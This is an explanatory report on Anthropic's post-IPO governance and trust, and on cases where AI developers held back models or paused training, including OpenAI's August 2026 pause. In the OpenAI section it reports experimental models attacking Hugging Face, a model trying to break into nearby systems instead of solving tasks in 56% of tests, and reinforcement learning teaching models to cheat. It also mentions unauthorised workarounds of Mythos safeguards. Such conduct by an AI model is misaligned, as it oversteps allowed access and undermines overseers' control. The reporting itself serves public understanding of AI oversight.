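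Anthropic completed its stock market listing on November 20, 2026, after selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) lists the five classes of stock it now has. The "general vote" in the table covers most stockholder decisions, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits? |
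|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other stockholders | 49.9% of the general vote, at one vote per share | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

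Public investors can't outvote the founders even if they all agree. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of the company but have no general vote. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the co-founders each hold about 240 million Class A shares. Together they own roughly a tenth of the company, and the single Class F share makes their share of the vote about five times their share of the stock.

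If most of the founders can't agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes follow those of the Class A stockholders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow any takeover of the board.

Bebchuk and Tallarita argue that directors favor stockholders because stockholders elect them. Anthropic's structure largely removes that pressure, because outside investors don't control the election of any director. But the founders are investors too. At the offer price, each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion, so a delay that lowered the price by 1% would cost each of them about $200 million on paper. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which should make them care less about such a loss, though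 they may care about what the donated money could do.

### The fourth seat

The trust can't freely choose and remove all four of its directors. One of them is a "designated" director. If the trustees nominate someone for that seat, or remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of employees, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by the Chinese article 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). This also explains the purpose of Class E stock, the employees' stock that Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described in September as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Employees who leave for a competitor lose this stock, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026).

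The trust can fill three seats as it likes, and the founders can fill three others. To get a majority, the trust needs a seventh director whom either the nominating committee or the employees accept. Daniela Amodei, who is a founder, the company's president and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on that committee. The stock exchange's rules would normally require the committee's members to be independent directors, but they exempt companies that somebody else controls. Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the trust's power over its board, and this allows her to serve.

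Employees might be good judges in such a dispute. They understand the technology, and many joined Anthropic because they were worried about it. But they also own stock, and OpenAI's staff sided overwhelmingly with their chief executive in 2023. If employees had a formal vote, the trust would at least learn where they stood before it tried to change the board.

### Who could end the trust?

The trust's designers included what they called a failsafe, which let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would grow as the trust gained more directors. Under the old charter it was 75% of the voting power, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, and it rose to 85% in November 2025. Alternatively, stockholders could make such changes with separate majorities of the founders' stock and investors'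 preferred stock.

The 85% figure comes from a charter that Anthropic has since replaced, though it still circulates. The writer loops read the charter in force in early October 2026 and found that it gave other stockholders no way to override the trust. Even converting Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's agreement. Loops concluded that any power to dismantle the trust must be in the trust agreement, the document that governs the trustees, which was then secret. Anthropic published that agreement with its prospectus later that month.

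Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, reports that changing the structure requires substantial agreement from several parties. Both accounts suggest that no single group can end the trust. Neither establishes whose votes are needed or what percentage, so it is unclear whether the 85% rule survived the listing.

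If a rule still required 85% of the general vote, the founders would start with 50.1% and need another 34.9%, or about 70% of all Class A votes. They already own some of those shares, and big investment funds might well support them if the trust were delaying a valuable product. Without the founders, the investors could never get beyond 49.9%, so they need the founders to remove the trust under any rule that counts the general vote this way.

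This changes an argument that Fried and Reiter made before the listing. They considered Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's because a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust, as Fortune (2026) reported. AI Lab Watch, a critic of AI companies' safety practices, had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same power, arguing that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. If the Class F share now counts toward removal, both arguments apply mainly to the founders, who can protect the trust from impatient investors. Investors may be unable to protect themselves from a trust that the founders support.

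### A dispute over a launch

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a new model in March. In February its testers find that the model can plan attacks on electricity networks, and its engineers need three months to build better safeguards. Dario Amodei, the other founders and most investors think the existing safeguards are good enough, but the four directors the trust elected want to wait.

Management would make the first decision. The trustees could ask for the test results and urge caution, but they couldn't forbid the launch. The question may not even have to go to the board. Stokel-Walker found it unclear from the prospectus who has the final say on releasing a powerful but dangerous model, and the law professor Kevin Frazier told him that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the directors. The directors would still have a good chance of hearing about the problem, because the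 board has a safety and risk committee. In October its two members were Narasimhan and Liddell, both of whom the trust had chosen.

The four directors could then call a vote and win it 4–3. Amodei would have to obey or risk losing his job. If one of the four seats were still empty, however, the vote would be 3–3. Amodei could then break the tie and launch the model, assuming the new charter kept the old tie-breaking rule.

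If the four directors won the vote, the founders would have no quick way to respond. They could replace the three directors who already agreed with them, but they couldn't dismiss the other four. The employee vote applies only when the trustees try to fill the designated seat or remove the person in it, so the founders would have to wait until that director needed to be nominated again.

They would do better to change one director's mind, since all four owe their duties to the company and don't have to follow the trustees' wishes. If a director in one of the three ordinary trust seats wavered, the trustees could replace that person before the vote. Replacing the designated director could take longer, because the nominating committee could object to the replacement and leave the decision to the employees, who might not vote until the model was already on the market.

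Investors could complain, sell their shares or sue. A lawsuit would probably fail, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Some suppliers have more practical leverage through their contracts. Google, for example, can tie part of its promised financing to revenue targets, according to Rijo. Zinner cautions that there is no evidence of a supplier using such rights to pressure Anthropic. The company could also afford to wait for a while. It raised about $117 billion from the listing and the accompanying private share sale, compared with about $71 billion of contractual commitments due in the year from September 30, 2026. It would still be earning money from its older models.

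As a last resort, the founders could try to change or end the trust. In a listed company, a stockholder vote usually takes weeks to arrange, and the dispute would become public. By then the engineers might have finished much of the work on the safeguards, so the trust's directors would have a good chance of getting a three-month delay. Keeping a model off the market for years would be much harder, since the founders could use that time to gather votes or wait for the designated seat to come up.

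Employees might not accept such a decision even if it were legal, as OpenAI's directors learned in 2023. Anthropic's directors could at least cite test results on a particular model. But their case would be weaker if the founders, whom many employees trust on safety, said publicly that the results weren't worrying.

### Is it enough?

Morley and colleagues called the trust a "modest experiment." Anthropic said in 2023 that it didn't expect the trust to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions. It expected the trustees to focus on long-range matters, such as making sure the company's leaders had reasons to test future models carefully and didn't put being first to market above everything else. On that account, the trust influences the company mainly by choosing directors, well before any dispute over a launch.

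That makes the choice of people unusually important. Frazier called it "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." He noted that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Trustees who choose their own successors can also pass on their habits, good or bad, and no one outside can vote them out.

In November, Tallarita and Frazier discussed the listing and what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicted sharply with profit (Frazier, 2026, *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*). Even with the trust choosing most of the board, any director who holds a lot of Anthropic stock will find it painful to approve a costly delay.

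Other experts worry about the standard that directors have to meet. They told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). Four directors who wanted to launch the model in March could say they were serving humanity by keeping a careful company in the lead. The trustees could replace them, but would first have to reject an argument that Anthropic's founders have made for years.

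### What the trust has done

The best public evidence of the trustees' influence on a product concerns Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic at first released only to selected organizations. Press reports say that trustees encouraged the company to limit the rollout. If so, they took part in a real safety decision, but there is no public sign that management wanted a wide release and gave way to them. Anthropic had its own reasons to be careful with a tool that could break into its customers' computers, and the available evidence suggests that it limited the release voluntarily, with the trustees' support.

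The trust isn't publicly known to have opposed management on anything, to have removed a director against the founders' wishes, or to have objected when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's frontier safety policy, in 2026. The trustees may have argued in private, or may have had nothing to object to. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee looked just as inactive until Zico Kolter had to testify about it, and no trustee has given comparable testimony.

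The publication of the trust agreement answered a longstanding complaint that outsiders could not read the rules that bind the trustees. Some related terms are still hard to find. Before the listing, loops noted that the trust seemed to be party to a separate voting agreement, which might require it to choose directors in certain ways. Morley and colleagues mentioned another agreement, on the trustees' access to information. Neither appears under its own name among the 33 exhibits that Rijo listed from the October filing, although other documents may contain the same terms. The trustees also do not publish their advice to the company or the warnings they receive about major actions, so outsiders cannot tell how often the trust has tried to use its powers.

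## When have AI developers held back products or paused work?

AI developers have held back models, turned down contracts and paused training, though before 2026 the money at stake was usually small. Executives seem to have made most of these decisions, sometimes because their employees insisted. No one has shown publicly that a safety board at OpenAI or Anthropic overruled management.

### Decisions before 2026

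In June 2018, Google told its staff that it would not renew its contract for the Pentagon's Project Maven when the contract expired the following year. Google had been helping the project use AI to analyze drone footage. Thousands of employees had signed a petition against the work, and some had resigned. That same month, Google published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million to Google, although its managers had hoped for much more. Other companies continued working on Maven, and Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025.

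In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote convincing text, because it feared that people would use it to produce fake text (Fortune, 2026). It released a small version first and larger ones in stages. OpenAI published the full model that November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two graduate students had already released their own copy. OpenAI had no commercial product at the time, so the nine-month delay cost it little revenue. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* credits the decision to the company's policy team rather than to Dario Amodei, who led the research.

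In June 2020, after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, three companies gave up some sales of facial recognition. IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon stopped selling its software to the police for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to American police departments until a federal law governed the technology's use. At the time, there were protests across the country, and Congress was considering a police reform bill that would have limited facial recognition. The bill failed, but Amazon extended its ban indefinitely in 2021. IBM reportedly agreed in 2023 to supply the British government with a system that could match faces.

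Holding back chatbots may have been the early decision that lost AI developers the most business. Google demonstrated a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 but didn't offer it to the general public, partly because wrong answers could have hurt the reputation of its search engine. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, by its own later account, chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and quickly gained a large lead among consumers. Google and Anthropic both released chatbots the following March. No law had required them to hold back or to release, and they stopped holding back once a rival had launched, as the race model predicts.

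### Claude Mythos Preview

Early in 2026, Anthropic's staff saw signs during training that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, would be unusually capable. The company worried that the model might damage its internal systems. Anthropic reported in the model's system card, a document on its abilities and risks, that for the first time it spent 24 hours checking a model's behavior before employees could use it widely. Employees began using the model on February 24 and found that it could discover unknown flaws in software and write working attacks on its own.

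Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's Mythos model found security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any computer running it. Mythos also found a flaw in a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the mistake. Attackers would have wanted the model as much as defenders did.

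On April 7 Anthropic therefore announced that it would give Mythos only to selected organizations for defensive work, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. Anthropic wanted them to repair the worst flaws before other developers released similar models, which it expected within 6 to 12 months. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz called the model the first since GPT-2 that a developer had at first kept from the public entirely. He thought the reasons were much stronger this time, because OpenAI had worried about unknown effects in 2019, while Anthropic had seen what its model could do.

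Anthropic's leaders chose to withhold Mythos even though the company's Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require it. The company had assessed the model under that policy and concluded that the risk of catastrophe remained low. A footnote in the system card says that the decision to withhold the model "does not stem from" the policy's requirements. On Anthropic's reading, the policy would have let it sell Mythos to the public despite the model's powerful hacking abilities. Trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) reportedly encouraged the restriction but aren't known to have overruled anyone.

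### What the Mythos restriction cost

Anthropic hasn't published an estimate of the revenue it gave up. It released a public version of the model nine weeks later, on June 9. The company was earning about $120 million a day that quarter. If an immediate public launch had raised its revenue by 10%, which is only a guess, the restriction would have cost it roughly $760 million. Anthropic also promised the selected organizations up to $100 million of free use, which would have cost it less than the list price, and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software.

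Restricting Mythos was a much smaller sacrifice for Anthropic than a pause in training would have been. Customers kept buying older models, and the company expected its revenue to more than double that quarter. Its employees also used Mythos heavily for coding and other work.

The government influenced how quickly Anthropic widened access to Mythos. In the spring, Anthropic proposed adding about 70 companies, for a total of roughly 120. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, the White House objected because it was concerned about security and whether Anthropic had enough computing power. On June 2, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic announced it was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries.

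Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that a release to the general public would need very strong safeguards against misuse, which neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built. A week later, the company released Fable 5, the same underlying model with safeguards added. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 automatically passes risky requests for help with hacking or biology to a weaker model.

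Anthropic and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before the launch, so the company may have finished them that week. Or it may have accepted weaker safeguards than it had wanted, since it had filed for its stock market listing on June 1 and its best model was still not on general sale. No public evidence shows which explanation is right.

Three days after the launch, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, apparently because someone had found a way around the safeguards. The company couldn't easily separate foreign customers from American ones, so it switched the model off for everybody. Anthropic called the problem narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) and complained that the same standard would halt nearly every new model in the industry. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models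 are back online after a two-week government standoff* that access had been restored. The interruption was not voluntary, but Anthropic's limits on hacking were, and they stayed in place after it ended. In October Anthropic was still vetting security professionals before giving them fuller access, in three tiers.

### Publicity or scarce computing power?

The danger from Mythos was real. By June the selected organizations had used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. In April federal agencies were asking to use it even though the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic, and Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that officials who disliked the company accepted that its tools could help or harm national security. Sceptics could argue that calling a model too dangerous to sell is excellent advertising, particularly for a company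 thought to be preparing a stock market listing. But Anthropic could have had both the publicity and the sales by launching the model with a dramatic warning, so a wish for attention explains the restriction less well than it explains the announcement.

A shortage of computing power is a more serious rival explanation, because a company that couldn't run its model for every customer might say it was limiting access out of caution. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*, the presidential adviser David Sacks and other officials believed that Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. Anthropic said computing power was "not a constraint," as Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported.

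A company short of computing power would limit how much people used the model, most simply by charging a high price and giving nothing away, while a company worried about hacking would limit who used it and for what. Anthropic chose its users by what they defended, gave them free use that consumed the supposedly scarce capacity, and kept blocking hacking requests after the public launch. Scarcity may still have influenced the timing and the price, since new capacity was on its way and Fable 5 cost twice as much as the company's previous top models, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic restricted access by user and purpose.

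Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorized group got around the restriction on the day of the announcement, using a contractor's access to reach Mythos.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

While Anthropic was testing Mythos, it was arguing with the Pentagon, which had signed a $200 million contract with the company in July 2025. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

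Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court ruling, recounts Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put language allowing "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. That month American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic reportedly raised concerns with Palantir, a defense contractor, about its technology's role in the operation. Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept the new language. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth declared Claude a "supply chain risk," a label the government normally uses for foreign adversaries, and three days later the Pentagon ordered Claude removed from military systems within 180 days.

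By the second quarter, the $200 million was less than two days' revenue for Anthropic. The supply-chain risk label was a much bigger threat, because it also barred defense contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work and might have scared off other customers. The White House considered an order to remove Anthropic from the whole government. Appeals judges thought in April that the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" while its lawsuit continued, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The amount of business Anthropic lost is not public.

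Other leading AI developers signed new deals with the Pentagon after the talks failed. Hegseth had ordered the "any lawful use" language for AI contracts generally, so these developers presumably accepted some form of it, though they may have negotiated limits. The refusal therefore did less to keep AI out of surveillance and weapons than it might have if every supplier had also refused.

### What the courts decided

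Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the courts ruled differently. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation. She found that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights and noted that the Pentagon kept seeking to work with Anthropic after calling it a danger (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)).

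In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law covers the risk that somebody will "manipulate" a product so that it stops working. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that its motives didn't matter. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a future version would refuse a military task. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covered saboteurs, not a supplier that openly enforced limits on how its product was used. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same designation.

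Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considered it likely that the full court would agree. If the ruling stands, an AI developer that keeps a safety restriction the military dislikes could lose every customer that wants to use its models on defense work. Here the government pressed a company to be less cautious, though laws and governments usually push companies toward more caution.

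### Was it a safety decision?

The Pentagon dispute was only partly about safety. Anthropic wanted to keep selling Claude to the military while controlling two of its uses. It wasn't holding back a model or arguing that Claude was too dangerous for the military to have.

The limit on autonomous weapons is closer to a safety rule than the limit on surveillance, because a model that misjudges a target could kill the wrong people with no human there to stop it. The surveillance limit mainly protects civil liberties. Better testing would not address that concern, since a model that worked perfectly would make mass surveillance more effective. A safety board whose job is to decide whether a model has passed its tests might never have considered either limit.

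The case is still good evidence about whether a company will give up money for a principle. When Anthropic's executives turned down the Pentagon on February 26, they faced a government deadline and couldn't know how far the government would retaliate. They might have hoped that refusing would please staff and customers, and the company's revenue did grow quickly afterward, but the decision was risky when they made it.

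The two prohibitions were terms in the company's contracts, and no account of the dispute attributes them to a requirement in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei himself met Hegseth, and neither the directors nor the LTBT's trustees are known to have forced him to act as he did. Hegseth told Congress that Anthropic's leader "shouldn't have a sole decision-making" role over what the military did. His complaint describes a restraint that depended heavily on one executive. By late November, that restraint had lasted about nine months, through two lawsuits.

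### OpenAI's August pause

Of these cases, only OpenAI's pause stopped some of a developer's training. Immediately after its experimental models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored this work piece by piece as it added protections.

OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for customers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and is rewarded for good results. This can make it better at writing software but can also teach it to cheat. On August 18, 2026, the company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. Smaller runs, other research and work on products continued.

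On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The next day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.

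The large training run restarted on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first, and said the safeguards were now good enough for release. OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra later that month. The company hadn't announced a release date before the pause, so outsiders can't tell how many weeks of sales it lost.

### What the pause cost

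OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no dollar figure. Outside experts said the computing power used to investigate the Hugging Face attack had probably cost $4 million to $15 million (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). That is a trivial sum for OpenAI, but it doesn't include the cost of delaying its models.

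The new monitoring may cost more in the long run. Automated systems now check models for dangerous behavior as they work, and staff are supposed to stop the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. Its total computing bill would rise by less than that, because much of its computing power goes to work that these monitors don't cover.

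The delay also appears to have made Astra safer. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The company also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, in which models faced very hard tasks and could try to break into nearby systems instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Some of that improvement came from research that was already under way, but OpenAI also changed the product during the few weeks it waited.

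### What the policy required and what executives chose

OpenAI had committed in its Preparedness Framework to pause development of a model that reached the Critical level until it had suitable safeguards. The restrictions on Astra that began on August 7 are therefore one of the clearest cases of a written safety policy slowing a major model. Executives might have imposed them anyway, but OpenAI had already identified the danger in its policy, and ignoring the policy would have been embarrassing.

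OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning looks like a choice that executives made after an accident, and the policy doesn't seem to have required it. OpenAI described the pause on August 18 as already over, so it must have begun by about August 4, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. The pause also covered other models.

OpenAI did not mention a role for its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in any of the three announcements, and the two requests for delay that Kolter testified about in May predate these events. In August, Altman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, publicly explained the decisions, and there is no sign that anyone had to overrule them.

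### Would OpenAI have paused without the accident?

OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically." Two weeks later, it undercut this claim by announcing that it had paused training after the incident to make its systems more secure. The incident is the best explanation for the two-week pause, but a weaker one for the restrictions on Astra, which wasn't involved in the attack and was rated on its own test results.

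Federal and state officials were also paying attention. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) described growing efforts in Congress to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, and several states had written to OpenAI about the attack on August 4. The Trump administration was preparing a voluntary process for reviewing models before their release. Yet according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, a White House official said OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay Astra. No government is known to have ordered the pause, but executives could easily foresee that another accident might lead to government action.

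Commercial motives for the pause are harder to find. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for caution might have reassured some investors. But Altman was telling journalists that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment," meaning they sometimes pursued goals their makers didn't intend, and few companies would say that to attract investors. Keeping staff may have mattered more. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have left without a pause.

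OpenAI stopped part of its work even though its main rival, Anthropic, did not slow down. Four days before the August 18 announcement, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. The race model would predict that OpenAI would keep going in that situation. Two weeks is a short pause, however, and OpenAI restarted its largest run before the end of the month. A model that needed six months of work would have been a much harder test of OpenAI's willingness to wait. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman in 2023, welcomed the pause and argued that a developer should take as long as it needs to meet a reasonable safety standard.

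The table puts the four questions to each case. No safety board is known to have overruled executives in any of them.

| Case | What the company gave up | Who decided | Was law or government pressing? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google leaves Project Maven (2018) | A small contract and perhaps larger ones later | Executives, after staff protests | Not for restraint | The exit did, but Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025 |
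| OpenAI stages GPT-2 (2019) | Nine months, with little revenue at stake | OpenAI's policy team, by one account | No | Until the full release that November |
| IBM, Amazon and Microsoft limit facial recognition (2020) | Some sales, mainly to police | Executives | Yes, Congress was considering limits | Amazon extended its ban, while IBM partly returned to the market |
| Google and Anthropic hold back chatbots (2022) | A possible lead among consumers | Executives | No | Until March 2023, after ChatGPT's success |
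| Anthropic restricts Mythos (2026) | Nine weeks of general sales and up to $100 million of free use | Executives, with trustees' reported support | Not known at first, but officials later resisted wider access | The public got a version in June, with limits on hacking |
| Anthropic refuses Pentagon terms (2026) | A $200 million contract and an unknown amount of other defense work | Executives | Yes, against the restraint | Yes, as of late November 2026 |
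| OpenAI pauses training and delays Astra (2026) | Two weeks of some training, a later launch and extra monitoring costs | Executives, with a written policy requiring part of it | No known order, but new laws were under discussion | The largest run restarted on August 28, and the monitoring was meant to continue |

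## Have written safety policies held when they became costly?

OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August 2026 showed that a written rule can slow down a major model. Developers have mostly kept rules like that one, which required some computing power or delayed them by a few weeks. They have been less willing to keep a promise to stop for as long as safety requires. Anthropic made the best-known promise of that kind in 2023 and withdrew it in 2026, before the promise had ever required the company to stop.

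### How a frontier safety policy works

A frontier safety policy sets out which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what the developer will do if a model has them. For example, the developer might set a capability threshold for biological weapons, which a model reaches if it could significantly help someone with only an undergraduate science degree to make one. The developer's staff then test whether the model reaches the threshold. If it does, the developer has to add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and stronger protection against theft of the model. A named person decides whether the tests and safeguards are good enough to go ahead.

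Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives that decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy. They normally tell the directors and the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) afterwards. The directors and trustees must also approve the decision only if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. At OpenAI, senior management decides after the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release.

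The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to Anthropic's policy. The directors approve them after consulting the trustees, who have no veto. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, but it can still change the rules quickly. It issued five versions between February and July 2026.

Testing has proved harder than these policies assumed. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, according to Anthropic (2026), so the company could no longer argue strongly that the danger was low. But passing the tests didn't show that the danger was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. When the tests are this unclear, much depends on the judgment of the chief executive, who is also responsible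 for the company's revenue.

### Safeguards that developers added

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels and required higher levels for more dangerous models. In May 2025 Anthropic activated level 3 for Claude Opus 4, although it hadn't established that the model had crossed the biological threshold for that level. That July, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, as highly capable in biology and added safeguards without firm proof that the product needed them. No law yet required either company to do this.

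The main cost was in classifiers, separate AI programs that detect and block dangerous requests from users and dangerous answers from the model. A version Anthropic tested earlier in 2025 increased the computing power needed to run a model by about 24%. Anthropic later wrote that it had met the level 3 standard "at reasonable costs."

Eight days before Opus 4 came out, Anthropic made level 3 slightly easier to meet by no longer requiring its security to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The company argued that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the filters, so a few dishonest employees made little difference. That argument is reasonable, but Anthropic changed the rule just as it began to apply.

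Anthropic also left a large gap in its filters by not running its blocking classifiers on conversations with its contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious disclosure in the company's August 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting it, but for eleven months the safeguard was weaker than outsiders had reason to believe.

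In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) also admits smaller lapses. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic is presumably paying attention to its rules if it reports a three-day delay. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying the old schedule had led to rushed work.

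### Anthropic's promise to pause

Under its original policy, Anthropic publicly promised that it wouldn't train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards. If it couldn't build the safeguards in time, it would have to stop.

The promise always had an exception, which grew over time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 exception applied if any developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Because the exception was in a footnote, many people thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

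In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models that needed the level below. It argued that dangerous capabilities don't fall neatly into levels. Its descriptions of level 4 and above stayed largely blank.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations, "We cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It had previously committed to security strong enough to stop foreign governments from stealing future models, but that is now a recommendation. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards.

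The board reportedly approved the new version unanimously. If so, the directors whom the LTBT had chosen voted for it too.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The race model describes this problem. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

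Anthropic gave two other reasons. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies or governments to act, but this hadn't happened because its tests were ambiguous. The American government had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible without government help. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that nobody could yet stop the most capable governments from stealing a model.

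The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to overlook danger, since admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force it to stop. One threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't yet do this, but said that ruling it out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult." Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Version 3.0 removed this threshold, which the company's models were close to crossing, and kept only a higher one. The public lost less information than this suggests, because Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on the risk voluntarily.

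### When Anthropic would still pause

Anthropic still promises to delay development or release in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks. That promise lapses if Anthropic loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, it will also delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

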